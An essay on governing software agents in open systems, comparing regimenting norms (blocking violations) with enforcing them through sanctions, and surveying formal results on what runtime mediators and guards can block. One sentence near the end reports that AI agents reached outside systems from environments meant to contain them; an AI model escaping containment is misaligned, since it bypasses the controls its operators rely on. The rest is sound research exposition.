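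An operator can motivate enforcers by paying them or by sanctioning those who fail to enforce. Yan and colleagues give an example of the second method, in which another agent, bob, has two seconds to fine alice, and a further rule calls for bob's removal from the system if it fails to do so. They assume that the environment can remove bob, so the chain of enforcers ends with a sanction that no agent has to decide on. This is one of the ways out of the endless series of enforcers that Grossi and colleagues describe.

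Victims are a third source of motivation. The buyer of the lamps will report the seller to get the compensation of 6, so the marketplace doesn't have to pay anyone to look for violations. However, the compensation also gives buyers a reason to claim falsely that a crate came late.

Grossi and colleagues also consider regimenting the enforcer, so that it can punish only violators and reward only those who comply. They regard this as equivalent to automatic enforcement. An enforcer without discretion therefore adds little to what software could do alone, except that it can reach places the software can't. Yan and colleagues stress this reach, because they think central control becomes impractical in large, distributed systems and want agents to supervise one another instead. In *Gavel*, de Lima, Nardin and Sichman focus on discretion. They developed a framework that lets enforcers choose the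 most appropriate sanction, and criticised existing frameworks for restricting that choice.

### Kinds of sanction

Nardin and colleagues define a sanction broadly, as a negative or positive reaction to someone violating or complying with an expectation. Under this definition, a bonus for punctual sellers is a sanction, just like a fine for late ones.

Sanctions also differ in what they affect. A material sanction affects money, goods or opportunities, while a reputational one changes what others expect of the agent, and a psychological one works through feelings such as shame. Any of these can be formal, which means that an official body imposes it under stated rules, or informal, which means that other participants impose it on their own initiative. A late crate of lamps could lead to all six combinations:

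| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The marketplace deducts a fine | The buyer places its next order elsewhere |
| Reputational | The marketplace lowers the seller's official rating | Buyers warn one another about the seller |
| Psychological | The marketplace sends the principal a reprimand | The buyer writes the principal an angry message |

Informal sanctions require little from the operator, and participants can impose them for conduct that the marketplace doesn't detect. But the operator can't easily keep them in proportion. A seller that delivers a crate late might lose one customer or, if an exaggerated story spreads, most of its business. Psychological sanctions are the least certain to work in an open system, because the operator doesn't know whether an opaque agent has anything like shame. The ones in the table act on the human principal.

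Some sanctions can work whether or not the violator dislikes them. Yan and colleagues apply their scheme to myJoghurt, a laboratory plant that bottles liquids such as yogurt and milk. At each filling station, a valve agent estimates how fast the liquid will flow, and a unit agent supervises it. If the bottles contain too much or too little and the valve agent's record is poor, the unit agent tells the valve agent to adjust its estimate. After three violations in a row, the unit agent orders the valve to clean itself, since residue may be clogging it. After five, the agent in charge of the plant can stop sending orders to the station or call a person to repair it.

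The early responses in this sequence correct a fault, and the later ones take a faulty station out of use. Enforcement can therefore address incompetent agents as well as calculating ones, which partly answers the objection that fines work only on agents that weigh their losses. But the example does not fully carry over to an open system, because the plant's agents are on the same side. Yan and colleagues assume that the agents applying the sanctions always obey, whereas in a marketplace a rival firm's agent may not recalibrate itself on request. They also left tests in the physical plant for future work.

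### Learning from violations

For simplicity, the plant's design omits the controller and the legislator, the two capabilities that would let the system learn from experience. They matter to the case for enforcement because violations can reveal that a norm is wrong. Noriega and colleagues note that a system may perform worse when all its agents comply with a norm than it would if they broke it. In that case they recommend treating violations as alternative ways of doing things and changing the norm rather than targeting the agents that deviate. Grossi and colleagues suggest that when violations are frequent, the system could ask the agents to vote on changing or retracting the norm.

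A count of violations is ambiguous by itself. If a third of sellers deliver late, the deadline may be too tight or the fine too small. In *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018) deal with this by comparing violations with the objectives the norm should serve. While the system runs, one component records when agents obey or violate each norm and under what conditions. A second combines these records with data on whether the system is meeting its objectives, and decides whether to revise the norms.

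Dell'Anna and colleagues represent a norm by the condition under which it applies, what it requires or forbids, a deadline and a sanction. They call a revision a relaxation if fewer possible courses of events violate the new norm, and a strengthening if more do. Any other change is an alteration.

Their example of relaxation is a road 10 km long with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of €10,000. The objective is for no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but a car that keeps to the limit needs at least 40. The operator would therefore see from the records that obeying the limit prevents the objective from being met. The operator could raise the limit to 20 km/h, which allows a journey of 30 minutes, apply the limit only in heavy traffic, or end it halfway along the road. It could also keep the limit but cut the fine to €5, so that more drivers exceed the limit.

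In a second example, a 50 km/h limit with a €5 fine is meant to keep neighbourhood noise down. Drivers often break the limit, and the noise is too high when they do. The operator could extend the limit to the surrounding area, restrict the road to scooters, or raise the fine to €10,000. In a third example, cars from one end of a narrow road have priority. The rule works in light traffic, but when many cars arrive from that end, a long queue builds up at the other. An alteration could reverse the priority, though Dell'Anna and colleagues warn that the effects of alterations are hard to predict.

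These are thought experiments, and Dell'Anna and colleagues report no test results. They also assume a perfect monitor for every norm and prior knowledge of how each norm relates to the objectives. Lowering a fine so that more agents break the rule seems the weakest part of the proposal. It keeps a rule in force that the operator wants drivers to ignore, and it puts drivers who habitually obey rules at a disadvantage. Raising the limit achieves the same thing more openly. Adjusting sanctions makes more sense when the norm is sound but the membership changes. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira's *Adaptive deterrence sanctions in a normative framework* (2009) describes sanctions that vary with the population of agents, in this case agents that make contracts for businesses.

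The marketplace could use the same comparison on its delivery norm. Suppose it wants fewer than 3% of orders to end in a dispute, but 8% of punctual orders do, compared with 2% of late ones. Sellers may be packing badly because they are rushing to meet the seven-day deadline, in which case a ten-day limit might be better. Before changing the limit, the operator should check that the two groups are comparable, since the punctual orders might be mostly glass and the late ones mostly furniture.

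Changing a norm's limit doesn't require rebuilding the rest of the enforcement process. In Grossi and colleagues' model, the enforcers' duties refer to violations in general, so redefining what counts as a violation automatically redirects the existing punishments. This also makes careless changes risky, because one wrong definition would misdirect every sanction that depends on it.

A mediator can collect some of this information too, by logging the actions it refuses. The log shows how many agents tried to break a rule, but not what would have happened if they had succeeded. An operator that made it impossible to exceed 15 km/h would learn that drivers wanted to go faster, but would have no faster journeys to compare with the slow ones.

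Some violations must happen before anyone can learn from them. Late lamp deliveries are tolerable if they lead to a better deadline, but leaked patient records are not, because neither a fine nor a better rule will make them confidential again. The people harmed may also differ from those who benefit, since today's buyers wait for their crates while next year's buyers get the improved rule. Learning is also slow when violations are rare. If one order in 1,000 breaks a norm, the marketplace needs about 100,000 orders to observe 100 violations.

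Agents may also exploit the process. If sellers know that frequent lateness leads to a longer deadline, they have a reason to be late together. Dell'Anna and colleagues' approach offers some protection because it is based on the objectives as well as the violations. If mass lateness led to more disputes, that would count in favour of a stricter rule.

Defenders of enforcement can reply that blocking does harm that is harder to see. When a regimented rule is wrong, every refusal causes a loss, and the operator sees no successful violations that would alert it to the mistake. This argument is stronger when the rule might plausibly be wrong. The marketplace's operator has good reason to doubt that seven days is the right limit for every kind of goods, and it couldn't have blocked the late crates anyway. It would learn much less from letting agents bid money they don't have.

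## The case for choosing norm by norm

The marketplace's operator can regiment some norms and enforce others, for example by blocking overdrawn bids but fining late sellers. The arguments for each method depend on features of the norm, such as who controls the act and how much harm a violation does. The operator therefore needs software that supports both methods and a way to decide which norms to regiment.

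### Both methods in one language

Hübner, Boissier and Bordini (2010), in *A Normative Organisation Programming Language for Organisation Management Infrastructures*, noted that most languages for writing norms offered either obligations or regimentation, so designers could not pick the better method for their application. Their own Normative Programming Language (NPL) offers both. Each norm has a name, a condition and a consequence:

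norm *name*: *condition* → *consequence*

The consequence can be "fail", which regiments the norm, so that any action that would make the condition true fails. Otherwise it is an obligation, which gives some agent a task and a deadline. Hübner and colleagues use the example of a conference that limits papers to six pages. In simplified notation, and with an invented deadline, the two versions would be:

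norm length: paper has more than 6 pages → fail

norm length: paper has more than 6 pages → obligation(chair, decide whether to accept it, 2 days)

If the page limit is regimented, an author cannot submit a seven-page paper, whereas if it is enforced, the author can submit the paper and the chair has to decide what to do with it. NPL expresses a sanction as another agent's obligation to punish, without a separate command for punishment.

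A designer can also apply both methods to a single quantity. In one of Hübner and colleagues' sample programs, if a number exceeds 5, an agent named alice must bring it back below 5 within four hours. If it exceeds 10, another agent, bob, must sanction alice within a day. A norm with the consequence "fail" prevents the number from ever exceeding 15. A marketplace could treat backlogs the same way. A seller with more than 50 undelivered orders would have to reduce the backlog, a seller with more than 100 would receive a fine, and the software would not record a sale that took the backlog above 150.

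Hübner and colleagues reserve regimentation, in principle, for norms whose violation would put the organisation at serious risk. Their software, which translates descriptions of organisations into NPL, doesn't quite follow this principle. By default, it regiments limits on how many agents may share a task. In their example of a team writing a paper, only one agent may collect the references, and a second agent's attempt to take on the job fails. If the designer chooses enforcement instead, the second agent gets the job as well, and the editor has an hour to take on the task of sanctioning. The default looks more like a convenience, since having two agents collect references wouldn't put the organisation at serious risk.

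NPL makes it easy to switch a norm from one method to the other but gives little guidance on when to do so. Hübner's lecture slides *Normative Programming* (2015) still listed the choice between regimentation and sanctions as an open issue.

### A building that blocks some violations and audits others

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) is a research agenda for buildings where software agents act for occupants, owners and the power grid. Ghoroghi proposes that designers treat the choice between regimentation and enforcement as an architectural decision and make it separately for each rule, based on how much harm a violation would do and how reliable the checks are. A mediator, which Ghoroghi calls a verifier, simulates each proposed command on a model of the building before the command reaches any equipment.

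In the paper's worked example, an agent for the power grid asks an office building on a summer afternoon to cut its demand by 120 kW for two hours. The building has 60 seconds to commit. Its operator's agent offers to cut 150 kW by letting the cooling water run three degrees warmer. The verifier predicts that the top floor would reach 27.5 °C, with a margin of error of one degree. A rule caps occupied rooms at 28 °C to protect people who take no part in the negotiation. Since the top floor could reach 28.5 °C, the verifier refuses the command. The operator's agent then proposes cooling the building in advance and letting the water run only two degrees warmer. This delivers the 120 kW with a predicted peak of 26.9 °C, or 27.9 °C with the margin, and the verifier accepts it 47 seconds after the grid's request.

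The building also has a carbon emissions allowance, which Ghoroghi leaves to enforcement. Meter readings show afterwards whether the building has exceeded it. If this keeps happening, the responsible agent's reputation suffers and the agent may be excluded. Overheating immediately harms people who cannot renegotiate, and the verifier can predict it in time. One afternoon's carbon emissions matter much less, and forecasts of the grid's emissions are less certain than the thermal model's predictions.

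The choice depends on the margin of error. With a margin of *m* degrees, the verifier has to refuse any plan with a predicted peak above 28 − *m*, so the limit is 27 °C with a one-degree margin and 26 °C with a two-degree margin. Since 26 °C is the top of the building's ordinary comfort range, the two-degree margin would prevent the tenants' agent from accepting a slightly warmer afternoon in return for payment. Ghoroghi describes the one-degree margin as illustrative and says that real margins are commonly larger. Blocking may therefore rule out many harmless plans, even under a rule that seems an obvious candidate for it because of the harm involved. The agenda leaves open where to draw the line, and it reports no trials.

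The marketplace's balance check has no such margin, because the operator's ledger determines how much money an agent has. Many norms can be checked less reliably than a balance but more reliably than a norm that depends on a doubtful forecast. For those, an operator can combine regimentation and enforcement.

### Undoing an action

Where banning an action would be too broad, the operator can use a retarded precondition, which undoes the action only if its result is forbidden. In the die example, it undoes only throws of six. If the agent throws again after each six, it needs 1.2 throws on average to get a permitted result.

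Grossi and colleagues write the ban and the retarded precondition as follows, where φ describes the circumstances, *a* is the action and ⊥ stands for something that can never be true:

Blocking beforehand: φ → [*a*] ⊥

Undoing afterwards: φ → [*viol* | *a*] ⊥

The first line means that nobody can do *a* in those circumstances. The second rules out only those performances of *a* that end in a violation.

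They also give the example of a rule against taking the same action three times in a row. They argue that regimentation would have to predict whether the agent will repeat the action, whereas an undo can be applied after the third time. This example is less convincing than the die. A mediator that stores the last two actions can block a third identical one without predicting anything, but it can't use stored actions to determine how a die will land.

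Hübner and colleagues implement regimentation by undoing operations. Before each operation, their 2010 software saves a copy of the organisation's state. It then performs the operation and checks the norms, and if any of them produces "fail", it restores the copy. The moise-lang project's current documentation of NPL likewise defines a failure as an unacceptable set of facts that should be reverted. Undoing an action is as good as blocking it if no other agent sees or uses the result in the meantime. The 2010 software must therefore handle operations one at a time, because restoring the copy could otherwise erase another agent's legitimate work.

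The longer an action can be undone, the longer other people have to wait before relying on its result. Grossi and colleagues mention a tax rule under which the authorities check after three years whether somebody who left the country has stayed away, and retract the tax consequences of leaving if the person has returned. A three-year wait may be acceptable for a tax bill, but sellers could not plan around bids that remained provisional for even a few weeks. Undoing an action also cannot take back disclosed information, since restoring a database doesn't make anyone forget what they have read.

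### Holding the money

The marketplace cannot undo a seller's failure to ship a crate, but it can control what happens to the payment. In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller has done its part. Suppose the buyer of the lamps pays 60 on 1 March. The marketplace holds the money instead of passing it on, and its software follows three rules:

- If proof of delivery arrives by 8 March, pay the seller 60.
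- If it arrives between 9 and 22 March, pay the seller 54 and return 6 to the buyer.
- If 22 March passes without proof of delivery, return all 60 to the buyer.

The seller can still break the delivery norm by delivering late or not at all, but it can no longer keep the money without delivering. Escrow turns part of a duty performed outside the marketplace into a ledger entry that the marketplace controls, so the operator can regiment that part. The seller also cannot refuse to pay compensation for lateness, because the money has not yet reached its account.

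This protection has drawbacks. Honest sellers may wait a week or more for their money, and a buyer who needed lamps for an event gets only a refund. Escrow also makes proof of delivery more valuable and so more tempting to fake. If a seller sends an empty crate to get a courier's scan, or a buyer denies that a full one arrived, the software can apply the three rules correctly and still pay the wrong party.

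### Asking a person first

An operator who requires human approval regiments only the procedure, by blocking actions of a certain kind until somebody approves them. The approver's judgement replaces a rule that would be hard to write in advance. For example, the marketplace might let new sellers list expensive jewellery only after a member of staff has approved the listing. The conference chair who rules on an overlong paper also uses judgement, but only after the paper has been submitted.

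The operator has to decide what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. If silence counts as a refusal, an absent approver blocks every pending action. If it counts as consent after a day, the procedure only guarantees a delay, and an agent could submit its worst requests when approvers are likely to be away, such as on public holidays.

Approval is also too slow for some systems. In Ghoroghi's office, the 60-second limit leaves little time to consult anyone about a command. People instead approve changes to the most protected rules, such as the 28 °C cap, and judge agents' appeals against the verifier's refusals. If an appeal shows that the verifier was at fault, the agent receives compensation. Blocking stays fast because it is automatic, and appeals give the operator a way to find the verifier's mistakes.

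### Where the chain of sanctions ends

All these devices rely on something the operator controls, such as a saved state or the buyer's money, but a plain fine may not. *Rule Enforcing Through Ordering* (2023) describes large cities where traffic offences far outnumber what officials can handle. The authorities send out small fines almost automatically, and an offender who pays avoids legal proceedings. A large fraction of offenders ignore the fine, because officials cannot pursue everybody who doesn't pay and the offence lapses after a time.

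A fine that people can refuse to pay needs a further sanction behind it. Suppose a railway fines passengers who board without a ticket, and a guard removes any who refuse to pay. Removal needs no further sanction because the guard can do it without the passenger's agreement. If the railway threatened a second fine instead, the passenger could refuse to pay that one too.

There is a second way for the chain to continue, because the guard may not bother to remove anyone. Grossi and colleagues' analysis concerns this problem of getting enforcers to act. For a set X of norms, they write:

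Implement(X) = Enforce(X \ Regiment(X))

Regiment(X) contains the norms that the operator regiments or enforces automatically, and the backslash removes them from X. Enforce then adds norms for how enforcers must respond to violations of the rest. The operator applies the formula again to the resulting norms, until it has regimented or automated all the remaining ones. On the railway, "have a ticket" leads to "guards must deal with passengers who have no ticket", which leads to a norm for the guards' supervisors, and so on.

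The same gap exists in NPL. In the language's current version, an unfulfilled obligation can produce a record such as "sanction: fine bob 100", but according to the moise-lang documentation, an agent or the environment has to carry it out. If the marketplace's software deducts 100 from bob's balance in its ledger as soon as the record appears, bob cannot refuse to pay and no enforcer can neglect to collect.

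The marketplace can still close an empty account. Ghoroghi points out that sanctions in an electronic institution affect agents only to the extent that they value what the institution controls. Closing the account of a seller that was about to leave doesn't punish it, but it stops the seller from cheating anyone else there, whatever it wants, provided that it can't register again under another name.

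Enforcement in an open system therefore usually depends on a small regimented core. In the marketplace, that core is the logins, the ledger and the power to close accounts. This conclusion comes from reasoning about how sanctions work, not from experiments, so finding even one kind of sanction that works without such a core would limit its scope.

Peer sanctions are the most likely exception. A survey by Alechina, Dastani and Logan in Villata's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), a special issue of a logic journal, describes how a workplace can develop a norm about how hard to work. Colleagues criticise or even exclude people who do too much or too little, and no central authority is needed. Buyers could similarly stop ordering from a seller that cheats. The seller cannot refuse this sanction, because each buyer controls its own orders.

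Peer sanctions seem to work without a regimented penalty, but in an open system, refusing to trade with a cheat still depends on regimented logins. Colleagues in a workplace recognise one another by sight, whereas buyers in the marketplace know a seller only by its account. If the seller can open a new account or use somebody else's, buyers may unknowingly keep buying from it.

A boycott also works only if buyers keep refusing to trade with the cheat. The cheat can offer one of them a discount, and punishing that buyer would require another sanction. Boella and van der Torre propose that enforcers control one another, but this avoids an endless series of sanctions only if the enforcers do not collude. Criticism needs even less infrastructure than a boycott, but it works only if the agent or its principal minds being criticised.

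### The marketplace's three norms

The bidding norm is the clearest case for regimentation. In the simplified notation, the operator would write:

norm bid: bid exceeds available balance → fail

Every bid passes through the marketplace's software, which can check the ledger to see exactly whether the buyer has enough money. An overdrawn bid can take the goods from a buyer who would have paid, and an agent has no obvious good reason to make one. If the operator found that buyers often had money on its way from a bank, it could accept their bids provisionally and undo them at settlement if the money hadn't arrived, but sellers would then face some uncertainty.

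The operator should enforce the delivery norm, with escrow behind it:

norm delivery: buyer has paid → obligation(seller, deliver the goods, 7 days)

Regimenting the delivery deadline would achieve nothing, since refusing to record a late delivery doesn't make the goods arrive sooner. Sellers sometimes have good reasons to be late, and money can usually make up for the delay. The operator therefore regiments the payment, which it controls, and leaves the delivery to the seller. Disputes about damaged or missing goods still need a person to judge them.

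The market-division norm also needs enforcement, but of a more laborious kind:

norm division: evidence suggests that two sellers have divided the market → obligation(investigator, decide the case, 30 days)

The sellers can make their agreement by telephone, so the marketplace has no single act to refuse or undo. The software also can't tell from its ledger whether a seller has broken this norm. A seller that serves only northern customers may have agreed to leave the south to a rival, or its warehouse may simply be in the north. An automatic block would treat both cases alike. The investigator can ask for an explanation, and if the evidence shows an agreement, the operator can fine the sellers through the ledger or close their accounts.

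## Which norms a mediator can block

The marketplace's mediator can block an overdrawn bid, but it cannot block a late delivery or a secret agreement between sellers. Theorists of computer security and multi-agent systems have worked out fairly exactly why. Whether a mediator can block a violation depends on the form of the norm and on how much of the world the mediator controls. The form matters because a mediator decides about each action based on the past, and some norms have no moment at which an agent breaks them.

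### Violations that show at a definite moment

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the basic result on what a mediator can achieve if it can only watch a program and halt it. Firewalls and the parts of an operating system that protect files work roughly this way. Such a mediator has information about the steps the program has taken and the step it is about to take, but not about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

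These limits restrict the norms it can apply in three ways:

- The norm must judge each run of the program by itself, since the mediator observes only one run.
- If a partial run is unacceptable, every continuation of it must be unacceptable too. The mediator cannot let a bad partial run pass in the hope that it will improve, because the program might stop there.
- Every unacceptable run must become unacceptable after a finite number of steps, or the mediator would never have grounds to halt it.

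Norms that meet these conditions are safety norms, which require that some bad thing never happen. "Never overdraw" is an example, because the record up to the first overdrawn bid proves the violation and nothing later can undo it. The marketplace refuses bids rather than halting agents, but Schneider argues that adding the option to refuse an action doesn't enlarge the set of norms a mediator can apply.

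A liveness norm requires that something eventually happen, with no deadline. If the marketplace must eventually pay every refund, a refund that has been pending for 1,000 days could still go out on day 1,001, so no finite record can prove a violation. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may be denied a resource forever. Adding a maximum waiting time turns that rule into a safety norm.

Schneider also considers a service provider whose customers pay in advance. After a customer pays, the mediator can block every action by the provider except serving that customer, so the provider cannot take anyone else's money first. But the provider can still do nothing, leaving the customer without the service they paid for. A rule that payment guarantees service is not a safety norm, and no mediator of this kind can apply it.

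A mediator can't block violations of some norms because a single run doesn't contain enough information to identify them. One example is a rule that a program's public output must not depend on a secret number. If the secret is 7 and the program prints 7, that could be a leak or a coincidence. To tell which, the mediator would need to know what the program would have printed if the secret had been 8.

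A common workaround is to apply a stricter norm that the mediator can check. Schneider describes a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The mediator only has to remember whether the program has read a file. The rule prevents the file's contents from leaking in a message, but it also blocks every harmless message after the first read. The operator has to decide how much legitimate activity it is willing to lose.

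### Holding an action back

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) compare mediators that can only halt a program with ones that can also drop actions, insert actions, or both. They call a mediator that can do all three an edit automaton. They require any mediator's output to obey the norm, and any run that already obeys the norm to keep its meaning.

The benefit of the extra powers depends on whether the mediator may delay actions. Suppose it must pass on each permitted action before considering the next, as when an agent needs an immediate answer. If programs can attempt any sequence of actions, mediators with or without the extra powers can then apply exactly the safety norms. This is because a mediator that has changed a run that looks bad cannot deliver the original unchanged if the next step would have made it good.

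Mediators can enforce more norms if somebody restricts the programs beforehand. For example, if every program contains code that closes its files before it exits, a mediator can safely let a program open a file. The operator of an open system cannot count on this, because it does not control how other people write their agents.

When delay is acceptable, an edit automaton can do much more. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this with a market in which customers must pay for the apples they take. If a customer takes five apples, the mediator holds the action back. If the customer pays next, the mediator lets both actions through together. Otherwise, the mediator issues a warning and cancels the transaction. A mediator that can only halt has no good response when a customer takes five apples, because letting the action through risks theft and halting might stop a customer who was about to pay.

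The mediator can hold everything back until the whole record complies, then release it. For runs that end, this technique works for any norm that can be checked one run at a time.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extended the analysis to programs that may run forever. Edit automata can still apply some liveness norms to these programs, such as a rule that any program that acts must eventually perform an audit. The mediator holds back every action until the audit takes place. If the audit never takes place, none of the program's actions takes effect, so the program complies because it has done nothing.

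The technique fails when obligations overlap. For example, a rule may require a program to eventually close every resource it opens. The program could open a second resource before closing the first, a third before closing the second, and so on forever. It complies because it eventually closes each one, but some resource is always open, so the mediator can never release what it has held back. The same problem would arise under a rule to eventually deliver every order if a busy seller always had some order outstanding.

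A mediator must also be able to delay an action while deciding whether to block it. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a mediator cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the email should not go out. Delay changes the effect of other actions, such as a bid that the mediator releases after the auction has closed. Payments are easier to delay, which is why escrow works.

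### What makes a guard work

Mediators that halt programs are a poor model for a marketplace, which has to keep running. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) studies mediators for multi-agent systems that must keep running. Unlike Schneider's mediator, these have a complete map of what could happen. The map is a finite set of states, with arrows for the possible steps between them. A history is the finite path that the system has taken so far, and a run is a path that continues forever.

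A guard is a function *G* that takes a history *h* and returns the set *G*(*h*) of next states that it allows. It is deadlock-free if *G*(*h*) contains at least one state for every history *h* that the guard permits. A guard with a deadlock may prevent every violation, but only by leaving the system with no allowed next state after some permitted history.

Write *N* for the set of runs that comply with a norm and *R* for the set of runs that remain possible under a deadlock-free guard. When some runs comply, the guard regiments the norm if

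∅ ≠ *R* ⊆ *N*

which means that at least one run remains and all the remaining runs comply. It regiments the norm perfectly if

*R* = *N*

so that it forbids every violating run and no others. Alechina and colleagues call these enforcement and perfect enforcement, but both consist of blocking. The difference matters to the agents, because an imperfect guard also forbids things that would have broken no rule.

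Their example of a liveness norm uses two states, s₀ and s₁. The system can stay in s₀ or move to s₁, which it can never leave. A fact *p* is true only in s₁, and the norm is "eventually *p*". In the marketplace, s₀ could stand for a pending refund and s₁ for one that the marketplace has paid. A run that starts in s₀ complies if it moves to s₁ after any finite number of steps. The only run that violates the norm stays in s₀ forever.

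Alechina and colleagues consider a guard that insists on s₁ at once and a guard that always allows either state. A guard with a time limit falls between the two:

| What the guard allows in s₀ | Can the refund wait forever? | Compliant runs that the guard forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Only payment at the next step | No | All runs that wait even one step |
| Up to ten steps of waiting, then payment | No | All runs that wait eleven steps or more |
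| Waiting or payment, always | Yes | None |

No guard can permit every compliant run of this norm and also block every violation. To permit every compliant run, it would have to allow one more step of waiting after any number of steps, and then it would permit waiting forever. There is no best compromise either, since a limit of eleven steps permits every run that a limit of ten does and more. To regiment this norm, the operator therefore has to add a deadline that the norm does not contain.

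This is consistent with the edit automaton's handling of the rule about audits. The automaton could stop the earlier actions from taking effect, so an unfinished run counted as no run at all. A guard, however, deals with states that the system has already entered, such as one in which a customer is waiting for a pending refund.

Their safety example has six states and two possible runs from s₀:

s₀ → s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → s₃ → …

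s₀ → s₄ → s₅ → s₅ → …

Here *p* is true everywhere except in s₃, and the norm is "always *p*". The upper run breaks the norm when it reaches s₃, and the lower run never breaks it. A guard that allows only s₄ after s₀, and only s₅ from then on, leaves only the compliant run, so it regiments the norm perfectly. Alechina and colleagues prove that a guard can regiment any safety norm perfectly if it can look far enough ahead.

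The guard has to act before any violation occurs. States s₁ and s₂ both comply with the norm, so a guard that refused only s₃ would let the system reach s₂. The only next state from s₂ is s₃, so refusing it would cause a deadlock.

### How far ahead the mediator must look

Lookahead is the number of future steps a guard can examine before it allows the next one. With a lookahead of two in the six-state system, the guard starts at s₀, finds nothing wrong with s₁ and s₂, and allows s₁. One step later it can examine s₃, so it blocks s₂ and the system is stuck. With a lookahead of three, it can examine s₃ from the start and allows only s₄.

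The longest path from s₀ that visits no state twice is also three steps long. Alechina and colleagues show that, in general, some norms need lookahead as long as this path, so the lookahead required can grow with the size of the system.

The operator can prepare a list of bad states so that the mediator has to look only one step ahead. The operator starts with the states that break the norm, then keeps adding any state whose arrows all lead to states already on the list, until the list stops growing. In the six-state system, the list starts with s₃ and gains s₂ and then s₁. It doesn't gain s₀, because s₀ has an arrow to s₄, which isn't on the list. Once the list is complete, the mediator refuses any move to a state on it.

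Alechina and colleagues prove that a list like this is enough for every state-based safety norm. These norms require a condition to hold in every state, and the condition can depend on what happens a fixed number of steps later. For example, a norm might require that whenever a seller's last lamp sells, the listing disappears at the next step.

In some systems, the mediator has to check only the next step, even without a list. If the system can always stay in its current state, the mediator can refuse any step that would break an "always" norm without causing a deadlock. Under the balance rule, for example, refusing a bid of 120 from a buyer with 100 leaves both the buyer's balance and the auction unchanged.

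Checking each bid against the current balance may not prevent an overdraft when the marketplace also deducts automatic charges. Suppose a buyer with 100 in its account bids 80 on Monday, and the marketplace will deduct a storage fee of 30 on Friday. The balance covers the bid, but if the buyer wins and no money comes in before Friday, the fee takes the account from 20 to −10. By then there is no bid left to refuse, so the mediator has to refuse it on Monday. It could do so by looking ahead to Friday, or by subtracting the fee from the available balance in advance and comparing the bid with 70. Like the list of bad states, this adjusted balance makes lookahead unnecessary.

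These methods need a lot of computation in a large system. The time needed to prepare the list grows with the number of states multiplied by the number of arrows, and each added agent multiplies the number of states. Twenty agents with ten possible states each have 10²⁰ joint states. Looking ahead while the system runs is no easier. If every state has ten possible successors, there are 1,000 futures to examine within three steps and 10²⁰ within twenty.

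An operator can avoid most of this burden by choosing norms that concern one agent at a time, such as the balance rule. A norm about what twenty agents do together may require joint states, and a norm about past conduct requires states that also record that conduct. Operators therefore have a theoretical reason to prefer small, local rules, and mediators in working systems tend to use such rules.

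The map must also be accurate. It covers everything opaque agents could do, so it doesn't need to predict what they will choose. But if it omits a possible action, the guarantee does not cover that action. The guarantee also fails if the map treats an arrow as removable when the mediator cannot remove it.

### What lies outside the records

In the refund example, the guard could force payment by refusing to let the refund wait any longer, because the operator's own software pays refunds. If s₀ instead means that a crate of lamps is in the seller's warehouse and s₁ means that the buyer has received it, the diagram is the same, and the same guard regiments the norm in theory. In practice, the seller can leave the crate where it is, and the mediator can't prevent this because it can only refuse actions that an agent attempts.

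Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), build this limit into Schneider's theory by separating actions that a mediator can prevent from those that it can only observe. The tick of a clock is an action of the second kind. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three units of time.
- A delivery must follow every request within three units of time.

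The mediator can apply the rule about logins. It cannot prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can count ticks and refuse logins until enough have passed. It cannot apply the rule about deliveries, because a fourth tick after a request without a delivery breaks that rule, and the mediator cannot stop the tick.

The delivery rule is a safety norm because its deadline means that a finite record can prove a violation. Schneider had already noticed that a mediator cannot block violations of some safety norms of this kind, because it cannot stop time. Basin and colleagues give a general condition, which is that a mediator can block violations of a norm only if each violation results from an action the mediator can prevent.

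The marketplace's delivery norm fails this condition because the seller breaks it when the seventh day ends without a delivery. Adding a deadline to "deliver eventually" makes a violation provable, but a mediator still can't block it. Control over an action doesn't help either, because it lets an operator prevent the action but not compel it. For example, an operator that runs the only courier service can stop a crate from leaving but can't make the seller pack one.

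Noriega and colleagues draw a similar line between what is inside the computer system and what is outside it. A bank can prevent overdrafts because an account is an entry in its own records, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. It can refuse to pay the cheque, which keeps the account from being overdrawn. This regimentation protects the bank's records, but the shop that accepted the cheque may already have handed over the goods, in which case it bears the loss.

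Designers can partly choose which violations a mediator can block. Noriega and colleagues note that a designer can treat the services that handle physical goods as part of the system. The marketplace could require sellers to store their goods in its own warehouse before listing them. Its mediator would then block any listing for goods that hadn't arrived, and the marketplace would ship them after the sale, so sellers could no longer keep the goods after taking the money.

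This gives the operator a duty that nobody has regimented, because its vans can break down. It also costs much more than holding the buyer's money in escrow, and it doesn't suit goods that a seller makes to order. Extending the system to block one kind of violation can require the operator to take over much of the sellers' business.

Even inside the system, a guard covers only the actions that reach it. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the mediator recognises every way of sending a message, and he warns that some may be hard to find. Noriega and colleagues add that operators do not fully control the infrastructure beneath their systems. An auction site runs its own auctions but not the networks that carry the bids. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had reached real outside systems from environments meant to contain them.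 The proofs about guards remain valid, but they do not cover an agent that bypasses the guard.

### A violation made of permitted bids

The market-division norm is difficult for a different reason. Suppose ten customers, five in the north and five in the south, invite sellers to bid for supply contracts. Seller A bids only for the northern contracts and seller B only for the southern ones. Each bid arrives on time, from a registered seller, at a lawful price, so a mediator that checks single actions will let them all through.

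A mediator that remembers earlier steps can block a forbidden sequence, such as sending a message after reading a file. A longer memory would not help it block violations of the market-division norm, because that norm forbids no sequence of bids. A and B may bid in this pattern as long as they haven't agreed to it.

No guard can distinguish collusion between A and B from honest selling if the marketplace's records are the same either way. By definition, a guard's decision depends only on the history, so it must be the same for identical histories. The guard therefore either blocks two honest sellers or lets two colluding ones through. Lookahead doesn't help, because the same future bids are possible in both cases.

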